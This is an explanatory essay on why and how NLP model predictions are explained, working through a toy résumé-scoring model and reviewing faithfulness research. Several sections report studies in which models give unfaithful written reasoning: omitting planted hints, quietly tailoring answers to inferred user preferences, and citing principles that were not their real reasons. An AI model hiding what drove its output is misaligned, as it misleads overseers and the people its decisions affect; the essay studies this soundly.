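# Four purposes of explaining NLP model predictions: justification, debugging, control of unlawful bias, and discovery of unseen patterns

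## Four reasons to explain a language model's prediction

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text how words relate to one another. Organisations use these models to write, and also to sort, score and rank what people have written. For example, a model may label a review as positive or negative, flag a post as hate speech, or score a job application. Researchers call this field natural language processing, or NLP. A model's prediction is whatever it outputs for one input, such as a label, a score or an answer, even if the output has nothing to do with the future.

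An explanation is an account for people of why a model made a particular prediction. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) describes it as an interface between a model and its user, which need not capture everything the model does as long as it conveys something important. Older language software often needed no such interface. According to *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020), people could follow rules, decision trees and simple statistical formulas directly, and the neural networks that replaced them gave better results but were harder to follow.

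People ask for explanations of a language model's predictions for four main reasons: to justify a single prediction to someone it affects, to find the model's weaknesses, to detect and remove unlawful effects of gender or race, or to learn from patterns in the data that nobody had noticed. An explanation that serves one of these purposes may do little for another, and we can see why with a very small model.

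### A job application in five numbers

Imagine an employer that screens applications with a model far simpler than any modern language model. The model learned its numbers from past applications and from what recruiters decided about them. It starts every application at −0.3 and adds a fixed number for each word it recognises. One application contains four such words: "managed" (+1.2), "Python" (+0.8), "softball" (−0.6) and "women's" (−0.9). The total is

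−0.3 + 1.2 + 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.2.

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), turns any total s into a number between 0 and 1. For s = 0.2 it gives 0.55, so the model predicts a 55% chance of an invitation.

One way to explain that figure is occlusion, also called erasure, which means deleting a word, running the model again and recording how much the output changes. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied this method to neural networks that process text. It erased single words, phrases or the network's internal units and measured the change in the probability of the correct label. Occlusion gives the following results for the job application.

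| Word deleted | Total without it | Chance without it | Occlusion score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "managed" | −1.0 | 27% | +28 |
| "Python" | −0.6 | 35% | +20 |
| "softball" | 0.8 | 69% | −14 |
| "women's" | 1.1 | 75% | −20 |

A positive score means that the word helped the applicant. Without "women's" the same person would have had a 75% chance.

A word's occlusion score depends on whether it is measured on the total or on the chance. On the total, each score is exactly the number the model adds for that word, and the four scores sum to 0.5, the distance from −0.3 to 0.2. On the chance, the scores sum to about 14 points, but deleting all four words lowers the chance by only 12 points, from 55% to 43%. The logistic curve bends, so the effect of deleting a word depends on the total before the deletion. Anyone who quotes an occlusion score should therefore say which output it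 refers to.

The difficulty is much greater in a real language model, because there is no list of fixed numbers and a word's effect depends on its neighbours. "Women's" may have a quite different effect in "women's softball team" than in "women's health clinic". Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes this as a limit of all scores for single words and reviews methods that score pairs of words or phrases instead.

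### What an explanation can look like

Occlusion is one method of feature attribution, which gives each word of the input a number for its contribution to the prediction. Gradient methods compute how much the output would change if the numbers that represent a word inside the model shifted slightly. LIME, a widely used tool, runs the model on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple formula to the outputs. SHAP, the main alternative to LIME, averages what a word adds over different combinations of the other words. SHAP and occlusion give the same results for the total in the job example because each word adds the same amount regardless of the other words, but there is no reason to expect them to agree on real models.

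The choice of method can determine whether a reader learns the direction of a word's effect. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared two methods on a network that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. For a post that the network had classified as medicine, both methods highlighted words such as "sickness", "body" and "discomfort". Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output backwards through its layers and divides it among the words, also showed that "astronaut" and "Shuttle" counted against medicine. Sensitivity analysis keeps the size of a gradient and drops its sign. Applied to the total in the job example, it would give 0.9 for "women's" and 0.8 for "Python", without showing that the first word hurt the applicant and the second helped.

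A counterfactual is a copy of the input with one thing changed, used to test whether the prediction changes too. The application without "women's" is an example. Counterfactuals fit an old idea in philosophy that Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, recommends to builders of explanation tools. People who ask for an explanation usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, so the answer depends on the alternative. The applicant got 55% rather than 75% because of "women's", and 55% rather than 27% because of "managed". Both answers are correct, and a person who hears only one gets a one-sided picture. Buijsman also thinks that a single counterfactual explains little. On the causal theory he reviews, a good explanation contains a general rule for working out what would happen under a range of changes. The job model's five numbers are such a rule, while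 one altered copy of the application shows the result of only one change.

Language models can also write out reasons in ordinary sentences. Sun describes systems that predict first and then write an explanation, systems that write the explanation first and derive the prediction from it, and systems that learn to produce the two together. Chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, looks like an explanation, but researchers introduced it to make models more accurate on problems that take several steps. Written reasons are the easiest kind to read, but they can include considerations that played no part in the prediction.

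Finally, an explanation may describe what happens inside the model, between input and output. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) calls this mechanistic interpretability and contrasts it with local explainability, which starts from a model's predictions on particular tasks. Much recent work uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's internal numbers as many features. Only a few features are active at once, and people can often name them. In a large screening model, one such feature might respond to any mention of women's sport, whatever the wording. This kind of work was rare among the 50 NLP papers that Danilevsky and colleagues surveyed, of which 46 explained individual predictions and four explained a model's workings as a whole. But they searched for explanations that justify predictions, so the count understates how much work there was on explaining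 whole models.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the employer's software attaches a sentence to the 55%: "The applicant has led a team and knows Python, but has fewer years of experience than other candidates." A recruiter would find this convincing, but the part about experience is false, because no number in the model relates to it. The sentence "The word 'softball' lowered the total by 0.6" is true, but the same recruiter might well not believe that a hobby had counted.

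The two sentences differ in faithfulness and plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) asked the field to keep apart in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the prediction was right. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's estimate that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there because, unlike an obviously bad one, it gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

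People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because they would not need the explanation if they already knew how the model reached its output. Researchers have to test faithfulness with experiments on the model. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so it will be wrong somewhere, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input, instead of looking for a counterexample that disproves it.

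An explanation can be useful without showing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of an imagined tool that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation. Sun therefore treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps someone reach a concrete goal, as a third quality alongside the other two. Whether an explanation has utility depends on which of the four purposes it is meant to serve.

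### Four questions about the same numbers

Someone who has to justify the prediction to the applicant or a manager needs to know whether these numbers, including the −0.9 for "women's", produced the 55%, and whether they are defensible reasons. The explanation concerns only this one application. It has to be faithful to the model and understandable to the person who receives it. An explanation that left out "women's" would be easier to defend, but it would misrepresent the model.

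A developer who is debugging the model wants to know whether these numbers reflect what makes a good employee or whether the model has learned a shortcut, a surface pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Here the −0.6 for "softball" looks at least as suspicious as anything else. The developer also wants to know whether the fault recurs across thousands of applications, and can tolerate explanations that no applicant would want to read. Samek and Müller (2019) likewise note in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary users may be content with a coarse picture, while developers need all the available detail, including the evidence against a prediction.

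Someone checking for unlawful discrimination needs to know whether the score depends on the applicant's sex. The −0.9 for "women's" is direct evidence that it does. The −0.6 for "softball" may be indirect evidence, if women mention softball more often than men do. Deleting "women's" from the model's vocabulary would remove the first effect but not the second, and it would not show whether women with other hobbies fare worse.

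The aim of discovery, by contrast, is to learn something new about the world that the data came from. The model learned from recruiters' decisions, so the +1.2 for "managed" can reveal at most that recruiters tend to invite people who write that word. Even a perfectly faithful explanation cannot settle whether those people do the job better.

### Where the list of purposes comes from

Lists of reasons for explaining AI systems appeared in the late 2010s, and they only partly overlap. Samek and colleagues gave four reasons in 2017: verifying the system, improving it, learning from it, and complying with legislation.

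Their example for verification comes from medicine. A model that estimated the risk of dying from pneumonia rated patients with asthma and heart problems as safer than healthy people. Fewer of those patients died because doctors had kept them under close supervision, but the model learned only that they were less likely to die. Relying on it blindly would have increased the number of deaths. On improvement, they argue that developers cannot fix weaknesses they do not understand, and that two models with the same accuracy may rely on quite different features. Their example of learning is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move decided the game, and an expert commentator said he had never seen a human play it. Compliance covers the question of who is responsible for a wrong decision, and also the case of a person who wants to know why a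 bank's system refused them a loan.

A year later, in *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, Adadi and Berrada (2018) gave the list of reasons for explanation that most later writers cite: to justify, to control, to improve and to discover. Vilone and Longo (2020) restate them in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*: justifying means making a model's decisions more defensible, controlling means debugging the model and spotting potential flaws, improving means raising its accuracy and efficiency, and discovering means extracting new knowledge and relationships.

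Control and improvement are hard to separate, since developers look for flaws in order to remove them. In the chapter *Goals of Interpretability* of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, Christoph Molnar lists only three goals, to improve, to justify and to discover, and notes in a footnote that he counts control as part of improvement. He also puts the pneumonia model under improvement, although Samek and colleagues used it mainly to argue for verification. His choice seems right, since the doctors needed to know that the model had a bug.

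Legislation is the difficult entry because it covers two demands, that people receive reasons for decisions about them and that those decisions do not discriminate. In 2017 Samek and colleagues mentioned only the first, as a "right to explanation" in new European rules. Two years later Samek and Müller put anti-discrimination under the same heading and linked the two, noting that a rejected borrower may want the reasons in order to check that the bank obeyed anti-discrimination law. Adadi and Berrada include legal compliance in justification. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) lists the two demands separately, with credit scores that a lender must be able to account for under one heading and a recruitment tool that weighs certain demographics unfairly under another.

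There is a good argument for keeping the two legal demands apart. An explanation is what the law requires when it demands reasons, but it is only one of several tools for preventing unlawful discrimination, and perhaps a dispensable one. Buijsman accepts the philosopher Krishnan's argument that people can find and correct discrimination largely by examining a model's outcomes and training data, without knowing how it works inside, but adds that these checks may in practice miss problems that an explanation would reveal. In the job example, the employer could give reasons of a sort by truthfully telling the applicant that "managed" and "Python" raised the score, and still use a model that subtracts 0.9 for "women's". With control and improvement merged and the two legal demands separated, the earlier lists line up as follows.

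| Purpose | Samek and colleagues | Adadi and Berrada | *Goals of Interpretability* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justify a prediction | verification; compliance with legislation | justify | justify |
| Debug the model | verification; improvement | control; improve | improve |
| Control unlawful bias | no separate entry | no separate entry | no separate entry |
| Discover patterns | learning from the system | discover | discover |

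### What practitioners say they want

Zerilli (2022) observes that most research on explainable AI aims to help people assess whether an automated decision is justified, with less attention to control and improvement. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) studied what people want from explanations of language technology in practice. They interviewed 15 people between December 2023 and September 2024, including data scientists, engineers and academic researchers in nine countries, and sorted their motives into Adadi and Berrada's four categories.

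Justification was the most common motive. Nine of the 15 interviewees gave motives that the team coded as justification alone, such as winning users' trust or complying with regulations. Four more combined justification with control or improvement, and the remaining two fell under control. The table of motives has no category for discovery, and the team filed one interviewee's mention of "knowledge extraction" under justification. No one in the table named discrimination as a motive. The engineer who worked on matching résumés to jobs, the study's closest case to the invented employer, gave debugging as the motive.

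Eleven of the 15 said their current methods were not sufficient for their goals. All of them used SHAP, LIME or both, and six also used gradient methods. They valued faithfulness and simplicity most in an explanation, and a common complaint was that they had no agreed way to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

These figures need careful handling. The team contacted 94 experts, of whom 14 agreed to talk, and one more joined through a referral, so people with strong views on explanations may well be overrepresented. The paper gives the split between industry and academia as ten to five in one place and nine to six in another. Its coding is also questionable, because according to the text three interviewees wanted to debug their models, but the table lists them under justification only. This makes debugging look rarer than it was. The dissatisfaction concerns a particular set of tools.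 Most of the projects involved classification, and Dhaini and colleagues note that SHAP and LIME require too much computation to apply directly to large language models. The interviews therefore provide little evidence about how people rate written reasons or descriptions of internal features.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, reports a survey that produced a different ranking. Its 34 respondents were researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Understanding patterns in data and enhancing trust tied as their most common goals, at 58.8% each, followed by debugging at 52.9%. Only three people (8.8%) mentioned compliance with regulations. The survey was not limited to language technology, which may account for much of the contrast, since a scientist who fits a model to measurements has more use for discovery than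 a company that filters posts or matches résumés. With 34 respondents in this study and 15 in the other, neither ranking is strong evidence about the field at large.

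## Justifying a prediction: does the explanation give the model's real reasons?

Explaining a prediction means saying what caused it. Justifying it means showing that people are right to act on it. "The model subtracted 0.9 for the word 'women's'" explains part of an applicant's score and justifies nothing. "She has led two teams" might justify an invitation even if the model took no account of her experience. An employer who offers an explanation as a justification needs an argument to get from one to the other, and the argument has three premises:

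1. The explanation names the factors that the model used.
2. Those factors are good reasons for the decision.
3. Taken together, they are enough to support the decision.

A prediction can be correct even when this argument fails. The invented screening model adds 1.2 for "managed" wherever the word appears. Suppose an applicant writes "I managed to finish my degree while caring for my father" and uses no other word that affects her score. Her total is 0.9, which gives her a 71% chance of an invitation. She gets the job and turns out to be excellent. The explanation is faithful and the prediction was right, but "managed to finish" is no evidence that she has ever managed anyone, so the reason for the prediction was bad.

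A prediction can also be wrong even though the model's reasons were sensible. Another applicant really has managed a team and knows Python, which gives a total of 1.7 and a chance of 85%. But the job requires a driving licence, and the application mentions that he has none. The model has no number for that. Its two factors are good reasons, but they are not enough. Even a perfect explanation of the score would not reveal the problem, because it covers only what the model used, so someone who knows the job has to notice the missing requirement.

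A justified decision can also turn out badly. If the second applicant had a licence but had lied about the team, the employer would still have been justified in inviting him, given the evidence it had.

### Zerilli's two conditions

Zerilli argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that a brief, predictively accurate explanation is often enough for people to assess whether an automated decision is justified.

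Zerilli illustrates brevity with a council that bans tall buildings. Residents who want to know whether the ban is reasonable need the two or three considerations that moved most members, not scans of the members' brains. An explanation has predictive accuracy if its factors let an observer predict, well above chance, what the system will do with other inputs. Suppose a parole tool rates prisoners as high-risk if their offence scores above 8 for seriousness and they are over 21. Anyone who knows this can predict that an 18-year-old whose offence scores 7 will be rated low-risk. Zerilli requires predictive accuracy because we can trust an explanation of a past decision only if the same factors would produce the same decision again. He does not think prediction is enough, since someone could predict a system's outputs perfectly by running a copy of it and still not understand them.

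An explanation that meets both conditions gives people who already know the standards of the field, such as fair sentencing or prudent lending, what they need to judge the decision, but it does not make the decision a good one. Zerilli's example is an image classifier that LIME showed was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Snow is not a property of wolves, so people can dismiss this reason without knowing the network's internals.

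Zerilli is more relaxed about whether the factors are the ones the model really used. He allows an explanation to be highly idealised as long as it tracks the system's behaviour, and argues that we ask no more of human officials. This seems too lenient in one of his own cases. A model predicts reoffending from criminal history and age, both of which correlate with race, and an explanation cites race. Zerilli calls the explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores accurately. But someone who has to defend a particular score needs to know which of these factors the model used. Predictions for ordinary cases may not settle that, because race and criminal history are correlated in the data, so someone has to test the model by changing one and holding the other fixed.

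He does sometimes ask for a deeper account of the system, for example when the brief explanation predicts badly or includes a correlation nobody understands.

### Deleting words to test an explanation

Researchers usually delete words to test whether a feature attribution identifies the right factors. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy of such methods, traces the two standard measures to DeYoung and colleagues.

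Comprehensiveness is how far the model's score falls after removing the words that the explanation ranks highest. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only those words remain. According to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), a good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because its top-ranked words include everything the model relied on, and low sufficiency, because those words alone keep the model confident.

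Here is how two explanations of the original 55% would fare.

| Words named | Chance without them | Comprehensiveness (points) | Chance with only them | Sufficiency (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "managed", "Python" | 14% | 41 | 85% | −30 |
| "managed", "women's" | 48% | 7 | 50% | 5 |

The explanation that leaves out "women's" scores much better on both measures, although "women's" changed the total more than "Python" did. An explanation scores well on these measures if it names the words that support the prediction, and scores worse if it names a word that counts against it. An employer whose model does something embarrassing could therefore pass these tests with a flattering explanation. To catch the omission, someone has to delete only "women's" and see the chance rise to 75%.

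Deletion also produces text that nobody would write. "I managed a women's softball team and built its website in Python" becomes "I a women's softball team and built its website in". This is harmless in the invented model, which only adds up numbers. But *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) points out that a neural network was not trained on such inputs, so its score may fall because the sentence is broken and not because the missing words mattered.

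A common remedy is to replace a word with a neutral filler instead of deleting it, according to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026). *Gender Bias in Explainability* describes a softer test, which randomly blanks out some of the numbers that represent each word and uses the word's importance score to decide how many. *ICE* (2026) compared attributions with randomly chosen words and found that changing how text was removed could move the result by 44 percentage points. In 18 of 56 English set-ups that used deletion, the attributions were "anti-faithful", meaning they did worse than the random words. Comparing with random words is a sensible precaution, since deleting those breaks the sentence too. When words are replaced instead, the new words may carry some of the same information and make a good explanation look worse than it is.

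*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition. An attribution is faithful only for a stated kind of change to the text, within a stated margin of error, and only if the model was trained to handle text changed in that way. This deals with the problem of broken sentences, but it is little help to an employer that has bought a model and cannot retrain it.

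Some measures are too easy to pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes one that checks whether the word scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the real text and its output for a baseline. In the job example, that difference is 0.5. An attribution that gave all 0.5 to "managed" and zero to every other word would pass despite being badly wrong.

An older dispute concerned attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word contributes when a network builds up its representation of a text. They are available for every prediction without extra computation, and they look like an explanation. Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that they usually are not one. The weights agreed only weakly with gradient and deletion scores, and quite different weights often gave almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention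 is not not Explanation* (2019) that a network learns its attention together with its other parts, so swapping in new weights afterwards proves little. They also noted that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false. The exchange showed that the verdict depends heavily on the test, without establishing that attention weights are faithful.

### Slipping a hint into the prompt

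Many researchers assume that a language model's written reasons are its real ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, the method or a safety argument relied on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's computation.

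Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Its steps must make a difference to the answer, the answer must really depend on them, the text must disclose every critical cause (though not every internal computation), and the reasoning must be sound. The last condition fits poorly with the others, as they partly concede, because a model can reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately.

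Lindsey and colleagues traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked it how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

Few studies look inside the model like this. Most add something to the prompt that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then compare its answer with the one it gives without the push. If the answer changes, the push was a cause, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

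Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct one was always in the same position. In another they suggested an answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers, and Barez and colleagues report that these never mentioned the reordering. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* criticizes how people use this result, but accepts that it rules out a simple picture in which the question shapes the reasoning and only the reasoning shapes the answer.

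In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited models' written reasoning, for example by inserting mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. The models relied heavily on the reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. Larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

Unlike those models, reasoning models are trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omission. Reasoning models still did much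 better than ordinary ones in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), where DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the cue 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, which has no such training, 7%.

The newest results vary even more. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times, not counting switches under a hint that reordered the options, which rarely had any effect. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The rate also varied with the kind of hint.

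| Hint in the prompt | Answers it changed | Share acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

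These percentages depend heavily on the judging method, so a single faithfulness score means little without a description of the test. For the table, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint or merely mentioned it. A second procedure, which accepted tell-tale phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models, gave 97.3% for the professor hint instead of 53.9%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, nearly double what Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

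A further problem for justification is that the person affected by a decision often sees only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. Using a rough keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) finds that this gap depends on the type of hint. Models tended to mention in the answer that they had followed an expert's suggestion, but to leave out that they had used an earlier answer of their own or improperly obtained information. An employer that sends applicants only the final answer may therefore be withholding the text that more accurately reports what influenced the decision.

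Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used a setup closer to office work than artificial multiple-choice hints. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, along with evidence of what the user would like to hear. This evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it appeared either in the user's message or in a file returned by a software tool. They then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than looking for a passing mention. Every model recorded this decision less often when the evidence came through the tool, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models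 that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them record the decision more often. A screening system that looks up a hiring manager's old emails would combine the two conditions that reduced disclosure, because it would get the evidence through a tool and have to infer the manager's preference.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that answer yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", giving a different argument each time.

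### Can incomplete reasoning still be informative?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count an incomplete account as a false one. Any short text leaves out most of what happens in a network. They ran a hint test on three small models, and it marked at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful. In another test on the same chains, they replaced the whole text with three dots. This changed the answer in more than a fifth of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%, so the text had influenced some answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

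They also sampled many chains for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for Google's gemma-3-4b-it, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. More attempts made almost no difference when the hints were hidden in metadata or visual marks. So incompleteness seems to explain some of the omissions but not others. It is also a weaker excuse when the purpose is justification, because an applicant receives only one explanation, which may omit the decisive factor even if another attempt might have mentioned it.

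A more important reply is that written reasoning becomes informative when the model cannot do the task without it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave the models mathematics problems they could not solve, along with a clue to the answer. Some clues stated the answer, while others required several steps of work, such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

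METR also tested whether a reader could tell that a model had used a clue at all. It gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and 96.2% of those that had not. It did nearly as well with the simplest clues, which the models often didn't mention in their reasoning. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and this may have encouraged them to disclose that they had used them. However, the results still held when METR made modest attempts to get the models to hide their use of the clues.

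*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a model's written reasoning to test whether they carry through to the answer, and finds that how much the reasoning affects the answer depends on the difficulty of the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models can keep writing long after their answer is settled.

This is good news for people who monitor models for complicated misbehaviour, such as planned sabotage, but much less reassuring for the employer. A language model can probably score a job application without writing out any reasoning first, and it needs no written reasoning to use a word like "women's". Such a word resembles METR's simplest clues, which models could use without mentioning them. The detector does not solve this problem either, because it can show that something unstated affected the score but not what it was.

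Zerilli would say that this asks more of models than we ask of people, whose stated reasons are often rationalisations too. He adds that machine-learning systems are too simple to have ulterior motives, so we can assume good faith. But he had in mind classifiers that other tools explain, and the assumption looks weaker for models that write their own reasons. Barez and colleagues reply that training can teach a model to hide an objective, that in critical fields others can check a person's reasons against documents, and that researchers may inspect a model's internals in ways that law and morality forbid with people's thoughts. Even without a motive to deceive, a model can give a reason that leaves out the decisive factor, and that reason fails Zerilli's own test as soon as someone changes the factor.

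### Checking reasons against behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned that test into a measurement. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for yes-or-no judgements on short descriptions of people and situations. One task was to predict whether an employee would soon leave. Each model also explained its answer. Five other models then had to predict what it would answer for a similar case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

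(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 78% with it, the score is 0.08 / 0.30, or about 27%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped the predictors more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models lack.

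So written reasons are useful, but not reliable enough to trust one at a time. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the new case wrong. In one, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it swerved. Nobody could have seen from the text that the principle was not the real reason for the first choice. Cases like this were not typical. In the income task, changing a person's sex or race did not make misleading explanations more likely, but changing their education or occupation did.

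An alternative is to look for the cause by experimenting on the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that finds odd behaviour in a model, forms hypotheses about the cause, and tests them by editing the prompt and collecting 30 responses per edit. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that picks a random number. In 26 of 30 runs, it gave the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. Renaming the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut the errors to 1 in 30, so the names had caused most of the errors.

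Reading the model's internals did not replace making these edits. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor access to three interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders, and asked it which edits would change the model's behaviour. The predictor did no better with any of the tools than by reading the conversation alone. The tools' output usually described both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified the feature as the cause of the behaviour.

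The employer can use the same method on a single disputed decision. If the employer added five years of experience to the application, the score would stay at 55%, which would show that the software's statement about experience was false. A full investigation by Karvonen and colleagues' system, with 5 to 15 such edits, costs one or two dollars.

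## Whether explanations help people judge a prediction

Justifications are for people such as a recruiter who has to decide whether to follow the software's recommendation. Even a perfectly faithful explanation is of little use to the recruiter if it doesn't lead to better decisions than the recommendation alone.

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's prediction when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong prediction is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. An explanation can reduce one and increase the other by the same amount. Suppose the employer's software recommends inviting or rejecting each of 100 applicants, and half of its recommendations are right. The recruiter either accepts each recommendation or does the opposite.

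| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 50) | 30 | 40 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 50) | 20 | 30 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 60 | 60 |

The explanations made the recruiter more willing to accept any recommendation, and no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

If the software had been right about 80 applicants, the same change in behaviour would have raised the number of correct decisions from 60 to 72. The recruiter could have got 80 right by accepting every prediction unread, so the rise alone does not show that the explanations helped the recruiter judge predictions. Experimenters therefore need to report separately how often people accept right and wrong predictions, and to compare the accuracy of the person and model together with that of the model alone.

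Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that this definition of appropriate reliance depends on luck. If two identical loan applications get the same prediction, but one borrower repays and the other defaults, the definition implies that the lender should have accepted one prediction and rejected the other. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when people follow a model that is more likely than they are to be right. This is a better rule for a recruiter, who cannot know the outcome in advance. But outcomes are easier to count, and luck matters less when researchers average over many people and questions.

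### Can a person and a model together beat either alone?

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations improved decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the model alone would have done better in nearly all of them. In one experiment, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the model's predictions and explanations, while the model alone was right 87% of the time.

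Bansal and colleagues ran experiments with 1,626 people, using questions on which the model was about as accurate as a person. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who had the model's help saw its prediction and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted words in the reviews or gave a short written argument for the logic questions.

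On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model alone 84%. People who saw the model's predictions and confidence were right 89% of the time, so a person and a model together can do better than either alone. Adding highlights gave 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy over showing the confidence score in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the predicted answer lowered accuracy when the model was wrong.

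Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong, people who saw its explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people easily spotted the model's mistakes on these reviews and so learned to rely on it less.

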